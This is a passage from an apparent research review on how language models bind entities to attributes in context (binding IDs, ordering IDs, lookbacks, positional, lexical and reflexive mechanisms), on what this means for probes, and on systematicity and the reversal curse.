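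The random vectors show that the size of the change alone is not enough to reverse the answers. This result is largely expected, since in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to anything the model is likely to use. The main evidence comes from the reversal and its cancellation, which the hypothesis predicted in detail.

The experiment also suggests that the tags are fairly stable from one text to the next, at least for the first few pairs. If the tags were effectively random in each text, they would have averaged out over Feng and Steinhardt's 500 samples, and adding the resulting vector would have done very little. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that a tagging system could work even with random tags, as long as different tags were far enough apart.

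The text named only countries but the answers were cities, so the model could still look up a capital after the swap. Feng and Steinhardt also tested a longer chain of reasoning with LLaMA 65B. They added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which color someone liked. Accuracy for the two people was 0.73 and 0.79 without an intervention, between 0.24 and 0.28 after swapping one set of tags, and 0.71 and 0.77 after swapping both. The model was less reliable on this harder task, but swapping one set still reversed most of its answers, so its reasoning used the altered binding.

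They found the same pattern in sentences that bind three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts." In each test they kept one of the three fixed, such as the country, and swapped the tags on the other two. Swapping one set lowered accuracy to 0.03 or less, and swapping both restored it to at least 0.99. Because one term stayed fixed, these tests only required the model to tell apart two pairs at a time.

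Feng and Steinhardt say a model "believes" a text when its answers fit that text. They use the word only as notation and make no claim about beliefs in the human sense.

### Similar tags and confused pairs

A model could draw its tags from a fixed list, or the tags could vary continuously. To find out, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs' tags in LLaMA 13B and then added new vectors to each pair. They made these vectors by mixing tag differences measured in texts about three people.

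When the two pairs received nearly the same vector, accuracy was close to 50%. When the vectors were far enough apart, the model answered correctly again, even for mixtures well outside the range of the measured tags. The usable tags therefore seem to fill a continuous region, the binding subspace, in which the model confuses two pairs more easily the closer their tags are.

This makes binding a matter of degree, as it was with Smolensky's overlapping roles, and gives a probe a quantity to measure. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt later based their propositional probes on similarity in this subspace, which they located by a different method.

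### How general are binding IDs?

If a model has a general system of tags, tags measured in one kind of text should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this with texts about three people and their countries. They removed the differences between the tags, which lowered accuracy to about a third, the rate expected from random guessing, and then added differences they had measured on other tasks.

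| Source of the tag differences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| All names listed first, then all countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colors and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| No difference added | 0.30 |
| Random direction | 0.31 |

The lists are especially useful because a tag that meant only "in the first sentence" could not distinguish their pairs. In "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", all four names are in the same sentence, and Alice is no closer to France than Bob is. Yet the tags from these lists worked almost as well as the original ones. Tags from colors and shapes, which have little in common with people and countries, still restored most of the accuracy, though the drop from 0.88 to 0.71 suggests that part of each tag is specific to its task. The biographies did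 worst, but this result is weaker evidence about the tags because each biography spans many tokens and the method assumes that an attribute has only one.

The swaps also worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt reported binding IDs in every sufficiently large model in both families and took this as an encouraging sign that models can become easier to interpret as they grow.

Size is probably not the underlying cause, though. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". In a transformer with roughly 100 million weights, they replaced the first pair's tag with the second pair's at the final token, or the reverse, and the answer switched to the other attribute every time.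 This result depended on the variety of the training data. The answer switched in 23% of cases when the vocabulary had only five tokens, and in 44% when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Small general-purpose models may fail to develop binding IDs because they have so much else to learn.

Li and Webb's test is less demanding than Feng and Steinhardt's. Li and Webb always put the first pair in the same two places in the sequence, so a tag for the first pair is hard to distinguish from an instruction to look in the second of those places. They also changed the tag only where the model was about to answer, and did not swap tags on the stored names and attributes.

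Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which binding works differently. The model sees two lettered options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then reads a film review and answers with the letter that fits. Because the options come first, the model has to bind each letter to its option before it reads the review. LLaMA 30B could not handle this unusual order, so they used Tulu-13b, a LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions.

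Feng and Steinhardt then copied activations into the first prompt from a second one with the letters swapped, "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". Copying only the activations at the last token of each option word and the space after it was enough to switch the model's answers almost completely to the letters in the second prompt. These tokens are the same in both prompts, so if their activations contained only the option and a tag for its place in the list, copying them would have changed nothing. The activation at the option must therefore contain the letter itself, which they call direct binding.

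It isn't clear whether the task or the model's extra training explains the difference, because the experiment changed both. The model may use direct binding because there are so few possible letters and options that it can store each combination. A probe can look for a directly bound pair in one activation, but with binding IDs it has to compare two. If it examined only the activation at "France", it would find the country and a binding ID but nothing about Alice.

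### Why is it enough to add a tag?

Language models can bind by adding tags, even though adding vectors usually destroys information about binding, as it did for the doctor and the nurse. Greff and colleagues describe the same problem for attributes. If the features for red, green, apple and pear are all active together, nothing shows which fruit has which color.

They can do so because the tagged vectors stay at separate token positions. The table compares the text about Alice and Bob with the same text with their countries swapped. For simplicity, it uses the same tag vector for a name and its country.

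| Position | Alice in France, Bob in Thailand | Alice in Thailand, Bob in France |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Alice + tag 1 | Alice + tag 1 |
| First country | France + tag 1 | Thailand + tag 1 |
| Second name | Bob + tag 2 | Bob + tag 2 |
| Second country | Thailand + tag 2 | France + tag 2 |
| Sum of all four | Alice + Bob + France + Thailand + 2 × tag 1 + 2 × tag 2 | Alice + Bob + France + Thailand + 2 × tag 1 + 2 × tag 2 |

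The first four rows distinguish the two texts, because France is paired with tag 1 in one and with tag 2 in the other. The sums are identical, so no probe could recover from them which country had which tag. Using different tag vectors for names and countries, as in Feng and Steinhardt's formulas, doesn't help, because each text would still add the same four tags to the sum.

A plain tag has this weakness because it shifts every vector by the same amount, whatever the vector represents. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a form of addition that avoids it, in which the network multiplies x and y by different matrices and stores the ordered pair as a single vector, Ax + By. Reversing the pair gives Ay + Bx, which is normally a different vector. Tensor products, which multiply each filler by its role, also solve the problem. A transformer that only adds tags needs neither method, since its architecture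 already keeps a separate vector for each token. Greff and colleagues note that separate slots are a special case of tensor products, in which each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Attention can then match the tags. Suppose tag 1 is (1, 0), tag 2 is (0, 1), and the model has brought Bob's tag, (0, 1), to the position where it will answer. Multiplying each number in Bob's tag by the corresponding number in a country's tag and adding the results gives a score of 0 for France and 1 for Thailand, so attention copies information from Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that some attention heads, the units that carry out these comparisons, might work this way, but they didn't identify any. Li and Webb found similar steps in their small transformer. Two heads in the first layer brought the tag to the final position, and heads in several later layers retrieved the attribute.

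Networks other than transformers can also produce the separate vectors. Li and Webb trained a network with no attention, which receives the whole sequence as one long vector, and changing the tag again switched the answer every time. That vector begins as a row of blocks, one per token, so each token's position is available to the network from the start. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the network then carries out the binding.

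Vision models provide some evidence about what happens when a single vector has to represent many objects. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed the vision model DINOv2-Large images of 18 colored shapes. The model has a vector for each patch of the image and one that summarizes the whole image. Their best probe recovered 48.5% of the information about which colors went with which shapes when it read the summary vector, and 92.2% when it read the patch vectors. The summary vector is learned and is not a plain sum, so it can keep some of the bindings. But after Huang and colleagues discounted what follows from knowing the colors and shapes alone, a linear probe recovered less than 1% from the summary vector, while a probe that could multiply numbers in the vector together recovered 37.9%. These figures measure what a probe can decode, and the model may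 not use all of it. Models that combine images with text also seem to rely on separate locations, since *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that they use places in the image much as language models use binding IDs.

A sentence can also require a model to store two bindings on one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" belongs with both people, and the model gets this information only at that word. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, followed this sentence with "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and tested whether models could complete statements such as "Alice is the one who prepares". Qwen3-32B, the smallest model they evaluated, did barely better than chance, and several much larger open models often made mistakes. A model could score up to 75% by storing one binding for each object and guessing the other, so a score well above 50% doesn't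 show that it stored both. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were almost perfect.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually got the difficult version right. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest several ways they might do it. The models might compress "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" into two distinct vectors and store both at "food". They might keep two sets of tags there, in separate directions. Or they might store one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop, which would keep the bindings at separate positions. Nobody has yet determined which is correct. If either of the first two is, a probe that reads one tag per token will miss a binding that the model has.

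## What happens with many entities and several relations?

Feng and Steinhardt tested binding IDs on texts with only two or three pairs. Ordinary documents mention many more people and things, and often state several facts about each. Later experiments therefore used longer lists and more relations.

### Tags that record order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama-2-7B texts that put seven objects in seven boxes. One begins "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ends with "Box Z contains the", which the model has to complete. They collected the model's activations at the box letter in this last phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the text mentioned the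 boxes, regardless of their letters. Dai and colleagues call this order information the ordering ID.

They then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction. One step changed the answer from the coffee to the stone, and two steps to the map. The control was imprecise, since three steps gave the map again and four gave the string, skipping the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each ordering ID covers a range of values along the direction, so equal steps can land in the same range twice or skip the next one.

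The ordering ID still has some of the properties of an abstract variable. It works for any box and any object. The model assigns these IDs in sequence, but they are not just the tokens' positions in the text. Filler words at the start of a text push every later token back, yet the number of filler words had almost no correlation with the value along this direction.

A variable in a computer program, however, gets its value only when the program assigns one. Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts so that the objects were no longer in the boxes. For instance, an apple and Box E were in different places. The ordering IDs of the apple and the box were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. So a shared ordering ID means that the apple was the first object mentioned and Box E the first box. In a list of simple sentences, an object and a box with the same position also happen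 to be bound. A probe that paired everything with matching ordering IDs could therefore wrongly report that the apple is in Box E.

The numbers follow facts more closely than a simple count of names would. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) used texts like "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In each of three models, when the question was about someone in Carol's position, the activation at the end of the prompt was closer to the average for second facts than for third facts in at least 96% of cases.

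Zhou also tested whether the numbers carry over from one text to another. Zhou averaged, over many texts, the change in the activation when a question switches from the first fact to the second. If a new list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding this average vector to the activation for a question about Petra should produce "amaranth". With four facts in each list, such vectors selected the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. Copying the whole activation from another text worked in 81%, 72% and 51% of cases respectively, so the averaged vector probably leaves out part of what Gemma and Llama use.

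The models learned this scheme during training. Zhou examined checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers saved copies as it trained. After 5 billion tokens, its activations seemed to identify a question by the person named in it. By 42 billion tokens, they followed the order of facts, although the model still answered only half of the questions correctly.

### Looking things up by number

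*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model uses ordering IDs to reach an answer, through a mechanism called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as an ordering ID. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention at that token compares the pointer with the addresses and retrieves the payload beside the best match. This suits a model that reads from left to right, because it has to store a story before it reaches the question.

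The stories have two characters who each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B finds the answer in two lookbacks. The activation at "coffee" contains the ordering IDs of Carla, the cup and the drink. In the first lookback, the question's pointers to Carla and the cup match their IDs at "coffee", and the model retrieves the drink's ID, which marks it as the second drink. In the second lookback, the model uses this ID as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

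To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from another story into this one. The other story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its correct answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. When they copied the activation from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from any layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. In those layers the activation evidently contained "the first drink" but not yet the drink itself, so the model answered with the first drink in the story it was given.

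Neither character in these stories sees what the other does, so the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the correct answer becomes coffee. Prakash and colleagues ran a story in which Bob could not see Carla and copied in activations from one in which he could. Copying only the activations at the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer when done in layers 10 to 23. Copying only those at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only copying both changed the answer. A lookback would produce this gap, because a new address does not match an old pointer. It is less certain what the model retrieves in this step, but initial evidence suggests it is the ordering ID of the character being observed.

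A model that handles these stories correctly has to distinguish what is in the cup from what Bob believes is in it. A probe that only bound the coffee to the cup would miss that difference. The detailed tests used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, all with two characters, so they don't show how well the method works with more characters.

### Three routes through a long list

Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger studied that problem in *Mixing Mechanisms*, using lists of up to 20 groups. A group might be a person and a drink, or a musician, a style of music and an instrument. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights, and used ten tasks. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten.

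The method copies one activation from a second text into the first. The texts were chosen so that each way of finding the answer would lead to a different word.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
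| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The activation comes from the last token of the second text, at a layer where the model has computed where to look but has not yet retrieved the answer. If the activation contains the position of Ann's group, the model will look in the second group of the first text and answer "jam". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism. In the lexical mechanism, the activation contains Ann's name, so the model will find Ann in the first text and answer "ale". In the reflexive mechanism, the activation contains a pointer to the word "pie" itself, so the model will answer "pie". If the change has no effect, the answer will still be "tea".

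With 20 groups, the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, relied almost entirely on position when the copied activation pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one that position indicated, as if the model represented position only approximately. Zhou's measurements may explain why. In lists of up to eight facts, the activations for neighbouring facts get closer together after the start of the list, which makes them easier to confuse.

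The 20% is how often the model gives the answer that position leads to when the experiment forces the three mechanisms to disagree. It does not mean that the model forgets the middle of the list, because in an unaltered text all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer on which they agreed.

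### Why models need a reflexive pointer

Storing the name with the drink is the obvious way to bind the two, but models also need the reflexive mechanism because tokens can't attend to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can contain Tim's name because "Tim" came earlier. When somebody asks what Tim loves, the model can search for the token whose activation contains "Tim" and find "tea".

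The question "Who loves tea?" requires the opposite search, for a token that contains "tea" and belongs to a name. No such token exists, because the model processed "Tim" before it reached "tea". But the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model looks back at the first "tea", retrieves the pointer and follows it to "Tim".

The results fit this explanation. In groups of three, models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first member of its group and on the lexical mechanism when it was the last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and to the token after it. When the answer came first in its group, blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 cut Gemma-2-2B's accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later, so that the lexical mechanism was available,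 accuracy was still 90% even with attention blocked from the question word to every entity in the list, in every layer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the activation contains a pointer to "pie" or the answer "pie" itself, already retrieved in the second text. They changed the second text so that its answer was a word missing from the first, such as "cod". If the activation contained the answer, the model should now say "cod". It didn't, as expected if the activation contained a pointer, because the first text had no "cod" to point to. The activation from one layer later did make the model say "cod", so the model wasn't suppressing words that were missing from the text.

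### Combining the three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized their findings in a formula that gives each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_P × N(i; p, σ) + w_L × [i = l] + w_R × [i = r]

The groups indicated by position, name and pointer are p, l and r. In the example with Ann they are 2, 1 and 3. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the name and the pointer each raise the score of a single group. N is a bell curve centred on p, which spreads the effect of position over neighbouring groups. Its width σ depends on p and is largest towards the middle of the list. The weights w_L and w_R can also vary across the list.

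The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's behaviour on the music task and compared its predicted probabilities with the model's on held-out cases. Agreement averaged 95%, where 100% means identical probabilities and 0% means no overlap. A formula that put all the probability on the exact position scored 44%, below the 50% for treating every group as equally likely.

That 44% understates the importance of position. A formula with only the bell curve, and no name or pointer, scored between 69% and 84%, depending on which member of the group was the answer. Much of the older account's error therefore came from treating position as exact. Removing position and keeping the name and pointer lowered the score to about 67%.

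The balance also shifts with the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups in the boxes task. As they added more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and positional information became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### The balance differs between models

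A model can count groups only if it has information about the order of tokens. Many transformers supply this information in every attention layer through rotary position encoding. Some newer designs vary the encoding between layers, or leave it out of the layers that attend to the whole text. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the three-way test on 22 models, with 20 entities in each list.

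Position accounted for the largest share of answers among the three mechanisms in all 13 models with the standard encoding. In all nine newer designs, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. Counting only answers that fitted one of the three, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma-4 model. The two groups did not overlap, though Llama-3.1-8B and Command R7B came close.

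These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra examined three small models that other researchers had trained in the same way but with different attention designs. Limiting some layers to a short window of text did not reduce the share of positional answers. Removing the position encoding from the remaining layers as well cut that share from 17.6% to 10%. The task also matters, since even the small model with standard encoding mostly used the lexical mechanism on this task.

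They also trained linear probes to read an item's place in a list of 20 from each model's activations. Accuracy was 95% for the standard design and 83% for the one with position encoding in only some layers. Probes for the object paired with the item in the text were about 99% accurate on both. The second model still held the bindings, but a probe that relied on list order would have recovered fewer.

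The design also affects the models' mistakes. Enouen and Galhotra asked the small models to find an entry whose label resembled those of three others. When the labels shared two of their four words, the standard design found the right entry 85% of the time and the newer one 57%. A model that retrieves by content may be more likely to mix up people with similar names or descriptions, while one that retrieves by position may be more likely to mix up neighbours in a list.

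### Several relations at once

An ordering ID for each entity is not enough when a text says several things about the same entity. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The ID "first person" fits both Phoenix and Perm, so it can't distinguish where Sean comes from from where he lives. Dai et al. (2026) proposed that models use two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, which together identify a cell in a grid.

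| | First relation: place of origin | Second relation: home |
|---|---|---|
| First entity: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second entity: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Dai and colleagues looked for this grid in Llama3-8B-Instruct with partial least squares, a method that finds the directions in which activations vary most closely with known labels. They used the activations of attributes, such as "Berlin", at layer 15, and the two numbers as the labels. Two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. When plotted along the first two, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities separated in one direction and relations in the other. The same structure appeared in Qwen3-8B.

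To test whether the model uses these numbers, Dai and colleagues moved the activation at a word such as "Berlin" to points across the grid and measured how strongly the model favored "Berlin" as its answer. The preference was strongest in Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the cell's center.

They also changed one number at a time. Their questions gave an example to follow, as in "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the answer is Berlin. The example supplies the relation and Jose's name supplies the entity. Raising the relation number by one at the example's attribute, Perm, made the original answer less likely and the answer from the next relation more likely. Changing the entity number at the name had the corresponding effect. As a control, they compared disturbing the activations along the grid's directions with disturbing them along random ones. Accuracy fell sharply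 as the disturbance along the grid grew, but hardly changed with the random directions.

When Dai and colleagues changed the order in which a text gave the facts about the second and third entities, each attribute stayed roughly at its relation's position in the grid, so the relation number is not simply the attribute's place in the sentence. The relations' meanings also matter. In texts where a person worked as a coach, served as an editor, hated being a guard and disliked being a student, attributes with similar relations ended up close together in the grid. This is hard to explain if the relation number is purely a count, and it suggests that a probe could confuse two relations with nearly the same meaning.

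Zhou found a comparable pair of numbers for sentences like "Alice loves Bob". The activation after a question depended on which fact the question was about and on whether it asked who loves or who is loved. Together, these two factors explained 65% to 82% of the variation between questions in the three models.

It is unclear how often models use the grid. Dai and colleagues chose questions with an example because a model could answer a direct question, such as where Jose lives now, by matching words in the text. They acknowledge that models may also use such shortcuts, and they did not measure how much each mechanism contributes. The causal tests therefore show that the grid matters when the model has to work out the relation from an example, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary questions, where the model could rely on the lexical mechanism instead.

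The grid's position in the activation space also varies with the topic. Directions that Dai and colleagues found in texts about one topic often predicted the numbers poorly in texts about another. Shifting the activations by the average difference between the topics improved the predictions. But Dai and colleagues calculated these shifts from attributes whose cells they already knew, so a monitor would first need labelled examples of any unfamiliar kind of text.

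### Which binding should a probe read?

Suppose a text lists twenty people and their favorite drinks, and a probe pairs them by comparing ordering IDs. The probe should do well at both ends of the list. In the middle, where the IDs overlap, it may pair the tenth person with the eleventh person's drink. The model may still answer correctly, because the activation at each drink also contains a name. The probe would then be wrong about both the text and the model, even if it read the ordering IDs as accurately as possible.

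Reading the names as well would help, but the three kinds of information are not all in the same layers. In the list itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the reflexive pointers in layers 6 to 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19. The range of useful layers can also end abruptly. Zhou's vectors selected the intended fact in 44% of cases at one layer of Gemma-3-4B and in none at the next. A probe that works well at one layer of one model may need rebuilding for another.

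High accuracy on ordinary texts would not reveal such a problem. Position, name and pointer normally indicate the same binding, so a probe that reads any one of them will give the right answer, whichever one the model relies on. If they disagree, perhaps because the model has confused two people, a probe that reads position could report the correct binding while the model acts on a wrong one.

A token can also contain information about more than one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters, each implying one trait, such as bravery. At the full stops in a character's description, their probe recovered that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. The model encoded the two traits in largely separate directions, so a probe can tell them apart, but only if its designers know to look for both. Otherwise,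 it may detect "brave" in Mark's description and assign it to Mark, when the trait belongs to George, the character described just before him.

A model may be unable to retrieve some of the bindings in a long list. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models lists of names with a task for each and asked for one person's task. They recorded how many pairs it took for recall to fall below the midpoint between chance and the model's score with a single pair. The number was 3 to 6 for Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, and 24, the most the test could measure, for Qwen2.5-3B. When a list exceeds a model's number, a probe whose output matches the text may have found a binding that the model has stored but can't retrieve.

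## What do failures of generalization show about binding?

Neural networks have a long record of failing on new combinations of familiar parts, which suggests an argument against looking for propositions in them at all. A network with general bindings could put any learned filler into any learned role. Networks often can't do this, so they must have something narrower, such as memorized combinations, and a probe for general bindings has nothing to read.

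The argument that failures of generalization show missing binding comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that connectionist networks lack constituents. Russin and colleagues note that this claim is testable, because it implies that networks should do worse than people on tasks that demand new combinations. But even if they do, failing a task doesn't by itself show that a network lacks binding, which is a conclusion about what is inside the network.

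### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, think that much of the field tests for behavioural systematicity but not for representational systematicity. A system is behaviourally systematic if it handles new combinations of familiar elements, and representationally systematic if its internal states have reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, but nearly all the benchmarks that cite them test behaviour.

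Psychologists know that success or failure on a task can be a misleading sign of what an animal or infant understands. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair. Some animals succeeded by responding only to how varied the items were, rather than by grasping sameness. An infant who doesn't search for a hidden toy may have lost interest in it but still know that it exists. Similarly, one part of a network might represent a combination correctly and a later part mishandle it. A probe on the earlier part would then find a binding that isn't evident in the output.

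The difficulty of a test also depends on the network's training data. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system can process "Mary loves John" if its training included other sentences with Mary as a subject and John as an object. Chalmers's experiment with passive sentences required roughly this level of systematicity. A strongly systematic system can also handle a word in a position where it never appeared in training, which Hadley considered closest to what people do.

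### Learning to jump twice

The best-known behavioural test is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network reads a command written in a 13-word vocabulary and must produce a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and dominated machine translation before transformers.

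The best network got 99.8% of commands right when tested on a random fifth of the 20,910 commands, held out from training. In one harder test, the training data contained "jump" only by itself, along with all the combinations of the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The best network got 1.2% of the new commands with "jump" right.

The networks reached 90.3% accuracy in the same experiment with "turn left". Lake and Baroni's explanation is that many other commands, such as "walk left", also involve turning left, so the networks had seen that action in longer sequences. They had seen jumping only on its own.

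This contrast weakens the argument that failure shows bindings are missing. A network with no general way of combining a verb with "twice" should have failed on both. These networks could apply "twice" to running, walking and turning left, but had not learned that "jump" is the same kind of word. Their internal vectors fit this explanation. On a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way, the similarity between "run" and "look" was 0.73, while the closest command to "jump" had a similarity of 0.15. After Lake and Baroni added 32 combined commands with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining "jump" combinations rose to 88.4%.

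The successes were also weaker evidence of rule learning than they seemed. In a typical run of the "turn left" experiment, the network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. Someone who had learned the rule would not make that mistake. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Joost Bastings and colleagues argued that a network can do well on SCAN without generalizing strongly, which makes both high and low scores a poor guide to its representations.

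### A new language in every prompt

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with the right kind of practice. Each prompt contains a new miniature language in which some words stand for colored discs and others for operations. If "fep" means a blue disc and "blicket" means three of whatever comes before it, then "fep blicket" means three blue discs. One color word appears only by itself in the examples, and the network has to interpret it in combination with an operation. This is the "jump" test again, except that the network has practised on 100,000 such episodes. Its weights are fixed during the test and word meanings change between prompts, so it has to bind "fep" to blue while running.

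Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 test languages used a set of operations that had already occurred in training, with only the names of the operations changed. This undermines the claim that the network can learn new rules. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network can bind, because the network still had to work out which word named which operation.

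Their other finding is more relevant to binding. In the three languages where the network did worst, it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly. In the worst one, it often treated the word for "twice" as "thrice". The prompt had only one example of "twice", and that example also contained "thrice".

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, kept Lake and Baroni's examples and changed only the final question. They tried 100 random questions, each with every possible assignment of words to colors. The network answered 51 correctly under all assignments and 25 under none. For the remaining 24, success depended on the assignment. On one question they examined closely, accuracy was 62% when the color word that had appeared only by itself meant green, and 16% when it meant yellow. If the network's bindings were fully abstract,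 the color would make no difference.

The network also failed to learn an operation that repeats a disc once or nine times, because every operation in its training had produced between two and eight discs. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though its training had included operations of lengths three and five.

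These results count against the claim that the network is perfectly systematic. They are weaker evidence that it has no bindings, since both replies examined only its outputs. On the 25 questions that it always got wrong, it might have failed to represent what the words meant, or it might have represented their meanings correctly and then applied the operations in the wrong order. It is also a small network trained only on this task. GPT-4, which had no special training on the task, scored 58% in Lake and Baroni's tests.

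### Facts that work in only one direction

Large language models can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the description before the name. On questions like "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. On questions like "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?", it gave the right description 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first instead, the model could not recall the name from the description, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

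The failure was milder for facts about real people. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given that parent, it could name the famous child in 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

The reversal curse, which resembles a failure of systematicity, concerns facts that a model has stored in its weights. Berglund and colleagues found that a model given "A is B" in its prompt can infer "B is A", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also distinguishes stored facts from facts in the prompt. A probe that reads a model's activations while it processes a passage is meant to detect bindings in the prompt. The reversal curse is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to read a model's standing beliefs from its weights.

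*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) includes a proof of how the curse arises in a simplified transformer. One block of its weights links each A to its B, and another links each B to its A. Training on "A is B" alone fills the first block and leaves the second at zero.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that a deeper cause of the reversal curse is the model's failure to bind two representations to the same person. When a model learns "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", it has to predict Mary, and her representation forms in the upper layers. When it reads "Mary Stone's husband is", she is the subject, and her representation forms in the lower layers.

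Wang and Sun tested this by removing the names and giving each person and each relation its own vector. A standard transformer then learned to reverse facts it had seen in only one direction. It scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where always ranking the right answer first would score 1 and always ranking it second would score 0.5. When they gave the people two-part names that partly overlapped, accuracy was 0%.

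Overlapping names cause a further difficulty, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. Suppose that recognizing Mary Stone produces activity α in a layer, recognizing Mary Jones produces β, and one training step tries to move their representations in directions g and h. Leaving out the step size, the representation of Mary Stone actually moves by

(α · α) g + (α · β) h

If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), this comes to 2g + h, so a third of the weight in Mary Stone's update belongs to Mary Jones. Wang and Sun built a network that predicts representations of people instead of their names, and it learned to reverse facts. Its accuracy fell as more people shared a name, until they added a memory layer that keeps the representations of different people separate.

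This sense of binding differs from the pairing of fillers with roles. Wang and Sun even cite Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding IDs as evidence that transformers are good at combining information in their input. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, attributing the failures to left-to-right prediction. In its experiments, models did almost equally well in both directions once their training data included both orders, which suggests that they had already learned inverse relations.

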